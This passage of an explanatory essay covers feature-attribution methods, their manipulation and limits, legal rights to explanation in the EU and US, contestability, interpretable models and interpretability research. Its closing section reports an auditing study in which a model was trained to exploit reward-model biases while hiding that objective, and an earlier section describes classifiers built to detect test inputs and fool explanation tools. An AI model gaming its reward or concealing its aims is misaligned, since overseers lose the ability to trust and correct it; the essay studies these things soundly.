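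In the German loan data, the discriminatory rule used only gender and the harmless one used the loan rate as a percentage of income. LIME ranked the harmless feature as most important for 91% of test applicants, and SHAP did so for 85%. A similar trick with the COMPAS data produced figures of 100% for LIME and 84% for SHAP. The systems built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the discriminatory classifiers in every test case, but those built to fool SHAP did so for only 80% of the loan applicants and 91% of the defendants.

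In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and got almost identical results. They also multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value and found the product harder to manipulate. But they tested it only against systems designed to fool LIME or SHAP separately, so nobody knows how well it would withstand a system designed to fool the product itself.

It is safer not to rely on explanations to rule out discrimination. If a model decides by gender alone, a table of its real decisions by gender will immediately show it. Subtler discrimination is harder to find, but a test on real decisions contains no artificial applications that the model could recognise. A dishonest lender can also mislead people without any programming, by choosing a convenient reference or an innocent-looking counterfactual.

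### What nobody can infer from an attribution

SHAP has a mathematical limitation that affects even an honest lender with unlimited computing power. Its contributions always add up to the difference between the score and the reference, a property called completeness. They also satisfy linearity, meaning that if the features do not interact, each feature's contribution is what it would be in a model with no other features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for any method with both properties, someone who sees only the contributions may do no better than random guessing at how the model behaves near the case in question.

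The proof starts with one model in which the score rises with income near the applicant's present income, and another in which it falls. Because SHAP also depends on how a model scores people very different from her, a mathematician can adjust both models' scores for such people until income has the same contribution in each. The applicant then can't tell from this contribution whether earning more would raise or lower her score. The proof requires a flexible type of model, such as a neural network, and doesn't apply to a simple linear formula.

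To see whether such models occur outside proofs, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks. They trained ten on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals, and chose 20 test cases from each dataset. They used the contributions to predict whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Predictions from SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, as were those from Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes between a reference and the case. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

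Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 trials would be enough to check whether small changes in any of ten features make a noticeable difference, detecting over 90% of real effects without false alarms, assuming that the output cannot change too abruptly. Running that many trials takes little computation for a typical loan model but a lot for a large language model.

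*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extended the negative results to counterfactuals. The paper calls an explanation informative if it rules out some ways the model might treat other cases that the decision alone doesn't rule out. If the model may be arbitrarily complex, no finite number of SHAP explanations or ordinary counterfactuals is informative. They become informative if the recipient knows that the model is simple, for example that it is a decision tree that reaches each decision after only a few yes-or-no tests.

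If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the smallest change that would reverse a refusal, it is informative even for a complex model, because the recipient knows that no smaller change would work. In practice, programs search for counterfactuals using rules of thumb and cannot guarantee that they have found the smallest one.

A complex model that would have approved an applicant's loan if her income were €4,000 higher might still have rejected her if it were €5,000 higher. An applicant who hears only about the €4,000 will naturally assume that €5,000 would also have been enough. The bank can check by running her application again with €5,000 more income, €6,000 more and so on.

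Günther and colleagues use a strict standard. They count only what a recipient can conclude with certainty and leave probable conclusions to future research. Most loan models probably behave better than the worst case, and an explanation can be useful evidence about them without being proof. Still, the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues are a reason to check this rather than assume it.

### Long texts and open-ended answers

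A loan model takes a fixed list of features and produces a single number, but a language model often does neither. Suppose a bank's assistant reads 30 documents and writes a reply to a customer's complaint. To calculate Shapley values for that reply, someone must first decide whether the features are words, sentences or documents, and what number to divide among them.

*TracLLM* (2025) describes how researchers treat each text as a feature and apply Shapley values or LIME as before. Thirty documents have over a billion combinations, and the model must process a long text for each one tried. Sampling only a few combinations gives inaccurate results, while sampling many takes a lot of computation. Shapley values have the advantage of handling answers that depend on several documents together. If the reply needs one fact from the price list and another from the customer's contract, testing each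 document separately may make it seem that neither matters, whereas the Shapley calculation divides the credit between them.

The output poses a greater difficulty. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) concludes that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text, and that existing attribution methods need either outputs in a standard format or a correct answer to compare them with. An analyst could measure the probability that the model writes exactly the same reply, but this would count a reworded reply with the same meaning as a change. The problem largely disappears if the model has to answer yes or no, or give a job application a mark out of ten.

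Some methods look for the source of each part of an answer. *TokenShapley* (2025) links each token (a word or part of a word) in a reply to tokens in the documents, so users can check the reply against the evidence. It saves time by calculating Shapley values for a much simpler model, which looks for the most similar tokens. The results are therefore faithful to the language model only to the extent that the simpler model resembles it.

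The model may also have learned the answer in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts several methods to separate what the model learned in training from what it took from the documents. In its version of TokenShapley, a document counts as a source if its share of the total contribution is at least average, which for 30 documents is one thirtieth. Because the shares add up to one, they cannot all be below average. Unless every contribution is zero, the rule will therefore always identify at least one source, even if the model used none of the documents.

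Counterfactual tests are easier to apply to language models. An employer can change the name on a job application, have the model mark both versions many times, because it can give different answers to the same text, and compare the averages. The result shows how much the name changes this application's mark, and requires no theory about the rest of the text. However, someone has to think of testing the name, and a long document contains far more possible changes than anyone could try.

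Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that explanations produced after the event are inadequate for language models in public institutions, and proposes building an explicit reasoning structure into the system beforehand. One objection is that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. This is a fair criticism of LIME, but it doesn't apply to the employer's test, which records what the model did with two versions of an application. Such a record may or may not help a rejected candidate overturn the decision.

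### When an approximation is enough

An engineer looking for a fault can use an explanation that might be wrong. If SHAP assigns income a very large contribution for one applicant, she can look at the file and perhaps find that somebody entered a yearly figure as a monthly one. She corrects the figure and runs the model again. If the explanation was misleading, she has only lost an hour. Günther and colleagues accept this use, and object mainly to relying on explanations in legal or safety-critical settings, where people expect to draw firm conclusions. For example, a regulator who sees that gender has a contribution of zero should not conclude that the model ignores gender.

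Applicants don't need a complete account of the model either. In an example from Martens and colleagues, it is enough for a lender to tell a rejected applicant that $200 more income would have secured the loan, rather than list the 100 most important features. The lender can run the altered application through the model before sending the letter. The statement is then exact for that one change, though it describes the model only partially.

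The bank could tell the applicant who scored 10 points that approval needs 35, that she would have scored 40 without the missed payment, and that a longer credit history alone would not have been enough. It should add that these figures hold only if everything else stays the same and the bank still uses the same model when she reapplies. She then knows what to correct if the missed payment is somebody else's. If it is hers, she can't undo it, and the most useful thing the bank can tell her is how long it will count against her.

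## Legal rights to an explanation and the power to contest

A bank that tells a refused applicant all this may be doing more than the law requires. Her rights depend on where she lives. A right to hear the reason for a decision is often easier to use than a right to have the decision corrected. In the European Union, the leading case on what a company must tell an applicant concerned a phone contract that cost €10 a month.

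### A ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator turned a customer away because of a poor credit rating, which came from an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by giving the customer neither "meaningful information about the logic involved" nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. That finding was final, but the court that had to enforce it did not know what information the company had to disclose, so it asked the EU's highest court.

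In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025, a summary for the press). The court added that it may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. A bank would follow this suggestion by telling an applicant what she would have scored without a missed payment.

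Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy the GDPR, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The requirement to describe what the company "actually applied" also seems to exclude a general account of how credit scoring works, and may be hard to meet with approximations such as LIME.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A member state may not pass a law that rules out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The customer may still never see part of the explanation, and then has to trust that the authority or court has read it properly.

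Some national courts had required companies to disclose less. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes rulings by an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court under which companies had to disclose only the weight each factor carried across all cases. Such weights can mislead an individual. Income might account for half of a model's results overall, even though one applicant was refused because of her credit history.

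### Who made the decision

The GDPR gives people a right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing. Lenders that buy credit scores from an agency could exploit this wording. The agency could say that it only calculates scores and makes no decisions, and the lender could say that a member of its staff made the decision and that it does not know how the agency calculated the score.

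In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The agency is then the decision-maker under the GDPR, which is sensible because only the agency can explain the score. It is harder to tell whether a bank draws strongly on the score if its clerks overturn a third of the refusals than if they never overturn any.

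The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states implement through their own laws, avoids most of this argument. Górski explains that the right in Article 18(8) applies if a creditworthiness assessment merely involves automated processing of personal data. The lender must then give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances. An applicant who found out that a model had marked her down for writing in capital letters would therefore have grounds to complain.

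Górski considers the content of the right "anything but clear". A lender could take "logic" to mean anything from a statement that it used AI to a full set of equations.

### When Article 86 takes effect

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a right to an explanation that is not limited to credit decisions. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that screens job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the official text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk (*Article 86*).

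Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had looked at an AI system's score. It will probably help borrowers less, because it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring.

It is hard to work out whether anyone can use Article 86 yet, but formally it already applies. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers only Sections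 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, shows a general starting date of 2 August 2026 and no exception for Article 86.

Two other parts of the Act appear to leave the right to an explanation with nothing to apply to. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so they are also postponed, to December 2027. Under Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before that date only if the systems' design changes significantly from then on. Any system that rejects a job applicant in 2026 is in use before that date.

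Even if Article 86 depends only on the list in Annex III, which already exists, Article 111 still applies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also takes the view that the practical reach of the right follows the high-risk timetable. The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted Article 86, but the official texts suggest that it will have no practical effect before 2 December 2027. If an employer starts using a hiring system before that date and never changes its design significantly, Article 111 seems to exempt the employer indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

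### American notices

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give reasons, whether or not it used a computer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the reasons to be specific. In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published circulars interpreting this to mean that a lender could not excuse itself by saying its model was too complex to explain. The Bureau withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, so lenders no longer have a clear statement of how it would treat that excuse. The duty in the statute remains, and the withdrawal does not give lenders permission to use the excuse.

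The United States has no general right to an explanation. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to notify candidates. A Colorado law will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

A typical American notice might give "high debt-to-income ratio" as the reason for refusing credit. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, objects that the applicant cannot tell from this whether the lender calculated the ratio correctly, or whether removing a disputed debt would have changed the outcome. The European ruling also requires an account of how the company used the applicant's data. But if the company illustrates this by showing what result different data would have produced, it still chooses the examples.

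### Three uses of an explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) recounts that the inventors of counterfactual explanations wanted them to help people understand, alter and contest decisions. These three aims are easy to confuse. An applicant refused by a bank understands the decision once she knows that it was due to a missed payment. If she knows what to change to get a better decision next time, she has what researchers call recourse. She contests the refusal if she argues that the bank should not have refused her.

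*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as cooperative, because it assumes that the decision was sound. Contestation is adversarial, since the bank may prefer that nobody finds its mistake. A letter that helps an applicant seek recourse can therefore make it harder for her to contest the decision. Suppose a bank tells her that €4,000 more in yearly income would have secured the loan. The advice is good if her file is accurate. If the file contains a namesake's missed payments, the advice is still true, but following it would mean earning more to offset another person's debts instead of contesting the error.

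The two purposes also tend to require different information. Advice on recourse should mention things a person can change, such as savings. A letter written to give useful advice will therefore leave out fixed traits such as age or ethnicity, which evidence of discrimination usually concerns.

### Errors near a person's case

Many writers have assumed that explanations help people contest decisions, without saying how. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) supplies definitions that can be used to check this assumption. In the loan case, let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. Let *x* be her true details and *x̃* the details in the bank's file. The true probability that someone with details *x* repays is *p(x)*, the model's estimate is *p̂*, and the bank approves anyone whose estimate is above a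 threshold *τ*.

| Decision | Approve if | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | *y* = 1 | She would repay |
| Epistemically correct | *p(x)* > *τ* | People with her true details are likely enough to repay |
| Actual | *p̂(x̃)* > *τ* | The model, using the bank's file, rates her as likely enough to repay |

A bank's refusal of a loan applicant is normatively contestable if she would have repaid. It is epistemically contestable if the bank would have approved her under its own threshold, given her true details and the correct probability that she would repay. Suppose the bank requires a 90% chance of repayment and 80% of people with her details repay. The refusal is then not epistemically contestable, even if she is one of the 80%.

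Freiesleben and colleagues add a much weaker condition. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model makes an epistemically incorrect decision for some possible applicant with details similar to hers, or in symbols, if for some *z*

$$\lVert z - \tilde{x} \rVert < \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{d}(z) \neq d(z)$$

where *d̂* is the model's decision, *d* is the epistemically correct one and *ε* sets how similar the details must be. The model can be wrong about this neighbour and right about her.

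They prove that common explanation methods can establish only errors of this kind. Suppose a counterfactual shows that a rejected applicant would have got the loan with €10 more a month. If she is right to object that the bank should treat two such similar people alike, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval.

LIME helps her even less. It might suggest that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, which seems absurd. If LIME approximates the model well enough and her intuition is sound, the model must be misestimating some probability near her case, but the error may be too small to change anyone's decision. A third method, Anchors, looks for conditions under which the model's decision almost never changes. These conditions may conflict with a sound rule about what should be enough for a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues show that such a conflict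 can reveal a wrong decision in a case near hers, but not that her own decision is wrong.

Nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere, so a bank could admit to one and keep its decision. The applicant's intuition may also be mistaken, for example if she assumes that a higher income always makes repayment more likely. Exceptionally high incomes sometimes come from irregular self-employment.

These results concern wrong predictions, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination to others. Huang and Grote discuss a rejected job applicant who learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white and nothing else had changed. This gives him grounds to challenge the decision even if the model correctly predicted how well he would do the job, because the employer should not have used his race.

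However, he may never receive that explanation, because the employer chooses which counterfactual to give. The relevant counterfactual may also change several features at once. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if it treated her as a white woman or a black man, but accept her if it treated her as a white man. With ten features that an employer must not use, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

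### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think should persuade a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own standards. The most straightforward is evidence of incorrect data. Suppose the applicant who scored 10 points proves that the bank recorded the missed payment in error. With the entry corrected, she scores 40, above the 35 she needs, so the bank should approve the loan under its existing model and threshold. To keep the refusal, the bank would have to argue that its own model is wrong about people with her true details. If the error had been in the length of her credit history instead, correcting it would not have been enough to reverse the refusal.

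To contest a loan decision based on wrong data, an applicant needs to see the data in her file and have the bank run the model again. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend "what-if" access, which would let people try a limited number of alternative inputs. Huang and Grote think the best way to catch a wrong entry is to ask applicants to check their records. A counterfactual explanation reveals the error only if it happens to mention that entry.

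The second kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models, which is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank repeats its training procedure 100 times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and 70 of the models refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. Assuming her data are accurate, the procedure therefore has roughly a 30% chance or more of producing a model that gets her case wrong.

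Disagreement on this scale is a good reason for somebody to review her application, but by itself a rather weak reason to reverse the decision. It does not mean there is a 30% chance that the bank wrongly refused her, because if refusal was correct, the bank's model is among the 70 that were correct. Agreement would not prove much either, since 100 models trained on the same data can share a mistake.

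The third kind is overruling evidence, which is relevant facts that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating with AI can produce early drafts of the essay. A loan applicant might show that she missed the payment only because another bank had frozen her account by mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for ideal models, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But the bank probably has no model that includes frozen accounts, so the applicant has to persuade a person that the evidence matters. This favours people with the time and confidence to argue.

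The paper argues that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this. People can express their point of view about an automated decision, and the preamble calls on companies to correct inaccuracies and minimise errors. These provisions convincingly support letting an applicant see and correct her data, but it is much less clear that they support making a bank train 100 models.

### What happened in 168 cases

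Stewart's survey suggests that evidence also matters in practice. It covers 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, in areas such as employment, credit, housing and criminal justice. Among cases that had ended, the people challenging a decision succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some evidence of how the system behaved, but in only 1 of the 11 where they had none. That one case concerned mass lockouts from a Californian benefits system, which officials reversed after a public outcry.

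Explanations made no visible difference to the success rate. Among people with access to evidence, it was between 92% and 94% whether the organisation had explained its decision in detail, partly or not at all. In four cases people received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four failed. Four cases is a very small sample, and the survey's tables give both 11 and 13 as the number of cases without access that had ended.

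The study has more serious limits, so Stewart does not claim that access caused the successes. Stewart classified all the cases alone, although a recheck of 50 two weeks later gave the same answer on access for 47. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, so many failures never reach a court. Plaintiffs may drop a case when the evidence shows nothing wrong, and judges may grant access more readily to people whose cases already look strong.

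The definition of access adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim (for example, that the system penalised applicants over 50) and no access if they could say only that it was biased. Plaintiffs with specific claims probably had better cases to begin with.

All six cases against online platforms failed, even though the plaintiffs had full access to evidence, because Section 230, an American law, protected the platforms from liability.

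Stewart discusses the American case *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a court considered a defendant's COMPAS risk score when sentencing him. Loomis could not find out how the program weighted the information about him, or compare his score with those of similar defendants. The Wisconsin Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the use of the score. Górski notes that the courts accepted the formula's secrecy where the decision had a separate rationale.

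In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* (2023), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission examined results for many job applicants, which showed that the company's hiring software had systematically filtered out people over 55. A rejected applicant who received an explanation of only her own result could not have seen this pattern. The company settled for $365,000.

These cases differed in more than access to evidence. The Commission is a government agency with its own lawyers, and it was enforcing a clear prohibition on age discrimination. Loomis was one defendant challenging a sentence that the court had other reasons to impose. The cases show how evidence can be used, but Loomis might still have lost with it.

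### Letting people run their own tests

Stewart proposes that people be able to test a system that has decided against them. In a hypothetical example, a 58-year-old called Maria scores 0.42 on a hiring test that requires 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference, but would not automatically have to reverse its decision. Maria could run up to 50 tests on the version of the model that rejected her, without seeing its parameters.

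Huang and Grote make a similar proposal but doubt that most people would know what to test. Someone with an unexplained headache may not realise which detail of her life is relevant until a good doctor asks the right questions. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers could similarly help rejected applicants work out what to test. They would also limit the number of tests, because unlimited queries could let outsiders reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it.

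An organisation could cheat by giving harmless answers to tests and applying a different rule to real applicants, much as the classifiers built by Slack and colleagues did with artificial cases. Stewart recommends unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for organisations that treat tests differently. The cost of offering tests might be tolerable, because few people use comparable rights. In the United States, some 200 million consumers with active credit dispute about 8 million credit report entries a year, though a quick online test might well be more popular than a formal dispute.

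### Explaining and justifying

Górski's more basic objection is that explanation rights can become a "regulatory fiction", where a company complies on paper and the customer gains nothing useful. An applicant who hears that her age contributed 40% to a refusal has received an explanation of sorts, but still does not know whether the bank was entitled to refuse her. Górski wants banks to provide a justification instead, one that sets out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them. A bank should not be able to justify a refusal merely by citing a credit agency's score, just as a judge cannot justify a judgment merely by citing an expert witness's conclusion.

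*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) uses a loan refusal to show how an applicant can contest both an explanation and a justification. The bank explains the refusal by saying that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is above its limit. It justifies the refusal by saying that lending above the limit would break its responsible lending policy and could leave her with debts she cannot afford. She can dispute the explanation by showing that the ratio is wrong, or the justification by arguing that a fair lending rule should override the policy.

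Górski is right that an explanation without a justification gives the applicant too little to argue with. But a justification written without knowing what the model did may be only an excuse. Suppose the model refused her because she wrote in capital letters. The bank could find a high debt-to-income ratio in her file and build a lawful justification around it, even though the ratio had no effect on the result. She might then spend weeks contesting that ratio. A justification can be trusted only if it relies on the facts that produced the refusal, and establishing those facts requires a faithful explanation of the model's decision.

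Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* raises the opposite concern, that explanations produced after a decision are too unreliable to justify overturning it. It concludes that a right to explanation is feasible only for models that people can understand directly. The concern is fair for explanations that approximate how a model works, but rerunning the model with a corrected entry gives an exact result, however complex the model is.

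### What explanation adds to a challenge

Explanations are still useful for starting a challenge, even when they cannot settle it. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. An explanation that reveals an error somewhere near an applicant's case will often meet the lower standard, and the reviewer can then look for evidence that would meet the higher one.

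The applicant who scored 10 points would not know she had anything to dispute until the bank mentioned a missed payment. The consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues more generally that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken automated decisions if they receive no reasons for them. She also learns from the explanation which evidence to collect, in her case proof that the missed payment is not hers. If the bank later gives a different reason for refusing her, she can ask why it changed.

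Explanations can also show people that a fact the model ignored is relevant. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a patient, Yaojun, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that it would not have made this prediction if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun, who is vegan, has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. His diagnosis is good evidence against the prediction, but he would have had little reason to mention it without knowing that the prediction depended on his diet.

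He still needs someone at the hospital with the authority to change the prediction. Diakopoulos points out that an organisation facing a challenge may deny responsibility, withhold information or delay, unless a court, a regulator or public pressure can make it respond. An organisation may also admit a mistake without correcting it. A credit bureau could agree that a missed payment belongs to someone else and still leave it in the applicant's file, where the next bank will see it.

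## How a model's inner workings are explained

A bank that reruns an application with a corrected entry learns exactly what its model does with that application, but learns much less about how the model will treat people whose details nobody has tested. To predict that, its staff need to know how the model works. This is easiest if they choose a model they can read, such as the scorecard that starts everyone at 500 points or a small decision tree.

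### Models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, points out that an explanation that copied a black box perfectly could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and nobody can tell when. This is a strong objection to approximations such as LIME, though not to rerunning the model.

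Many people assume that a readable model has to be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for tables of data whose columns mean something, and gives the example of COMPAS, the risk score used in the Loomis case. COMPAS takes in more than 130 facts about a defendant. A program called CORELS studied records from Broward County, Florida, and produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for

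- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida records, the two models had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. To find such a list, CORELS looks for the model *f* that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

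so that each rule has a price, *λ*. If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one error per hundred training cases to earn its place.

Short models also reduce the risk of clerical mistakes because they need fewer facts. If clerks enter each fact wrongly 1% of the time, a form with 130 facts has about a 73% chance of containing an error, compared with 3% for a form with three facts. People can also argue about a rule they can see. For example, a defence lawyer would quickly notice that the first rule on the list treats young men differently from young women.

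The Florida comparison with COMPAS shows that a secret questionnaire had no advantage over three public rules, but it is weak evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could probably read it if its owner published it. Rudin's work on failures in New York City's electricity grid is more relevant. Different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance, and the team gained more from readable models that let them find and correct faults in the data. However, the researchers who predicted deaths from pneumonia gave up some accuracy for a model they could read.

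A bank can only find out whether a readable model is as accurate as a black box by trying both. Rudin suggests two laws that would require this comparison. One would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model existed. The other would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. The second law seems easier to enforce, and it would give a regulator the accuracy figure it needs to judge whether the bank had a good reason to choose a black box.

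There is no such choice with a general language model. CORELS works from columns such as age and number of offences, which a customer's letter doesn't have, and nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that could answer any letter a bank might receive. The bank can let a language model read documents and leave the lending decision to a scorecard, so that staff need only check the figures passed between them. But if it also wants the language model to answer complaints, it has to study the neural network after training to find out how it works.

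### Activations and features

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. The model's parameters are the same for every text, while its activations change from word to word. An engineer with a copy of the model can record every activation, but they are hard to interpret because a single neuron, one of the model's small calculating units, typically takes part in several unrelated jobs (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, is a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

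The usual explanation for this is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron. It can instead give each concept a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons. Researchers call a direction a feature when it seems to stand for something.

Two neurons are enough to show the idea. Suppose a tiny network has to represent three concepts:

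| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 1 | 0 |
| Complaint | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Fraud | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three patterns, drawn as arrows, point in evenly spaced directions. Activations of (−1, 1.74) are twice the complaint pattern, so the text is strongly about a complaint. Neither neuron represents "complaint" on its own. The scheme works only if few concepts are present at once, because equal amounts of all three cancel out and leave both neurons at zero.

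In a real model nobody knows the patterns in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find them. It rewrites a list of activations *x* as a sum of features,

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0$$

where *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, *fᵢ* is how strongly that feature is present, and *b* is a constant. In the standard version, training minimises

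$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the error in reproducing the activations. The second penalises every feature used, much as CORELS penalises every rule. In the tiny network, the autoencoder could describe the complaint with strengths of 0, 2 and 0, for a penalty of 2*λ*. Strengths of 1, 3 and 1 would give the same activations, because the extra amounts cancel out, but the penalty would be 5*λ*. Training therefore favours the description with one concept in it.

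The autoencoder does not label the directions it finds, so a researcher or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and guesses what they have in common. A feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it, so researchers then test the label. They add some of the direction to the activations while the model is running, or subtract some, which they call steering, and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

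### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first. The model might have done something similar, or it might have memorised the answer from its training data.

To find out, the researchers built a replacement model. They replaced the neurons in one of the two main parts of each layer with 30 million features trained to do the same job. The other part, attention, moves information between words, and they copied its behaviour on this prompt from the original model. Where the features failed to reproduce the original activations, the researchers added a correction, called an error node, to make up the difference.

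They then calculated how much each active feature influenced the others and the final word, removed the features that hardly mattered, and grouped similar ones by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from input to output. In this graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour the word Austin. The model also used a direct connection from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step route.

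The graph describes the replacement model, which might work differently from Claude, so the researchers then intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it continue with something that was not a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

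That last experiment is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced the capital of California. The researchers also settled on their labels before measuring the effects, which made it harder to adjust their explanation to fit the results.

However, nobody can interpret the error nodes, and because the method copies attention, it can't explain why the model drew on one word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those they think they found only a small fraction of what was going on. The prompt about Dallas is nine words long, and a prompt containing thirty documents and a customer's complaint would presumably be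 harder to explain.

### Searching for a planted objective

An organisation accountable for a language model will more often have to describe what the model tends to do than explain how it completed one sentence. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues set up a game to test whether auditors could discover a tendency that a model had been trained to hide.

Researchers trained a model on invented documents about biases in reward models, which score answers during training. One invented bias was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model began to exploit other biases that it had only read about, for example by ending poems with a verse about the poem. This suggested that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

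Teams who did not know the objective then examined the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that several teams identified the objective, but that success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Few companies that buy a language model could see its training data.

Lindsey and colleagues later looked inside the same model and found a feature for the invented biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When they presented the same text without marking it as a conversation, the feature was active in one case out of 100. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would begin a verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%. The bias features contributed only weakly to the model's chocolate suggestions, which came mostly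 from a separate tendency to suggest chocolate for anything to do with recipes, so the objective built into the model did not explain all its odd behaviour.

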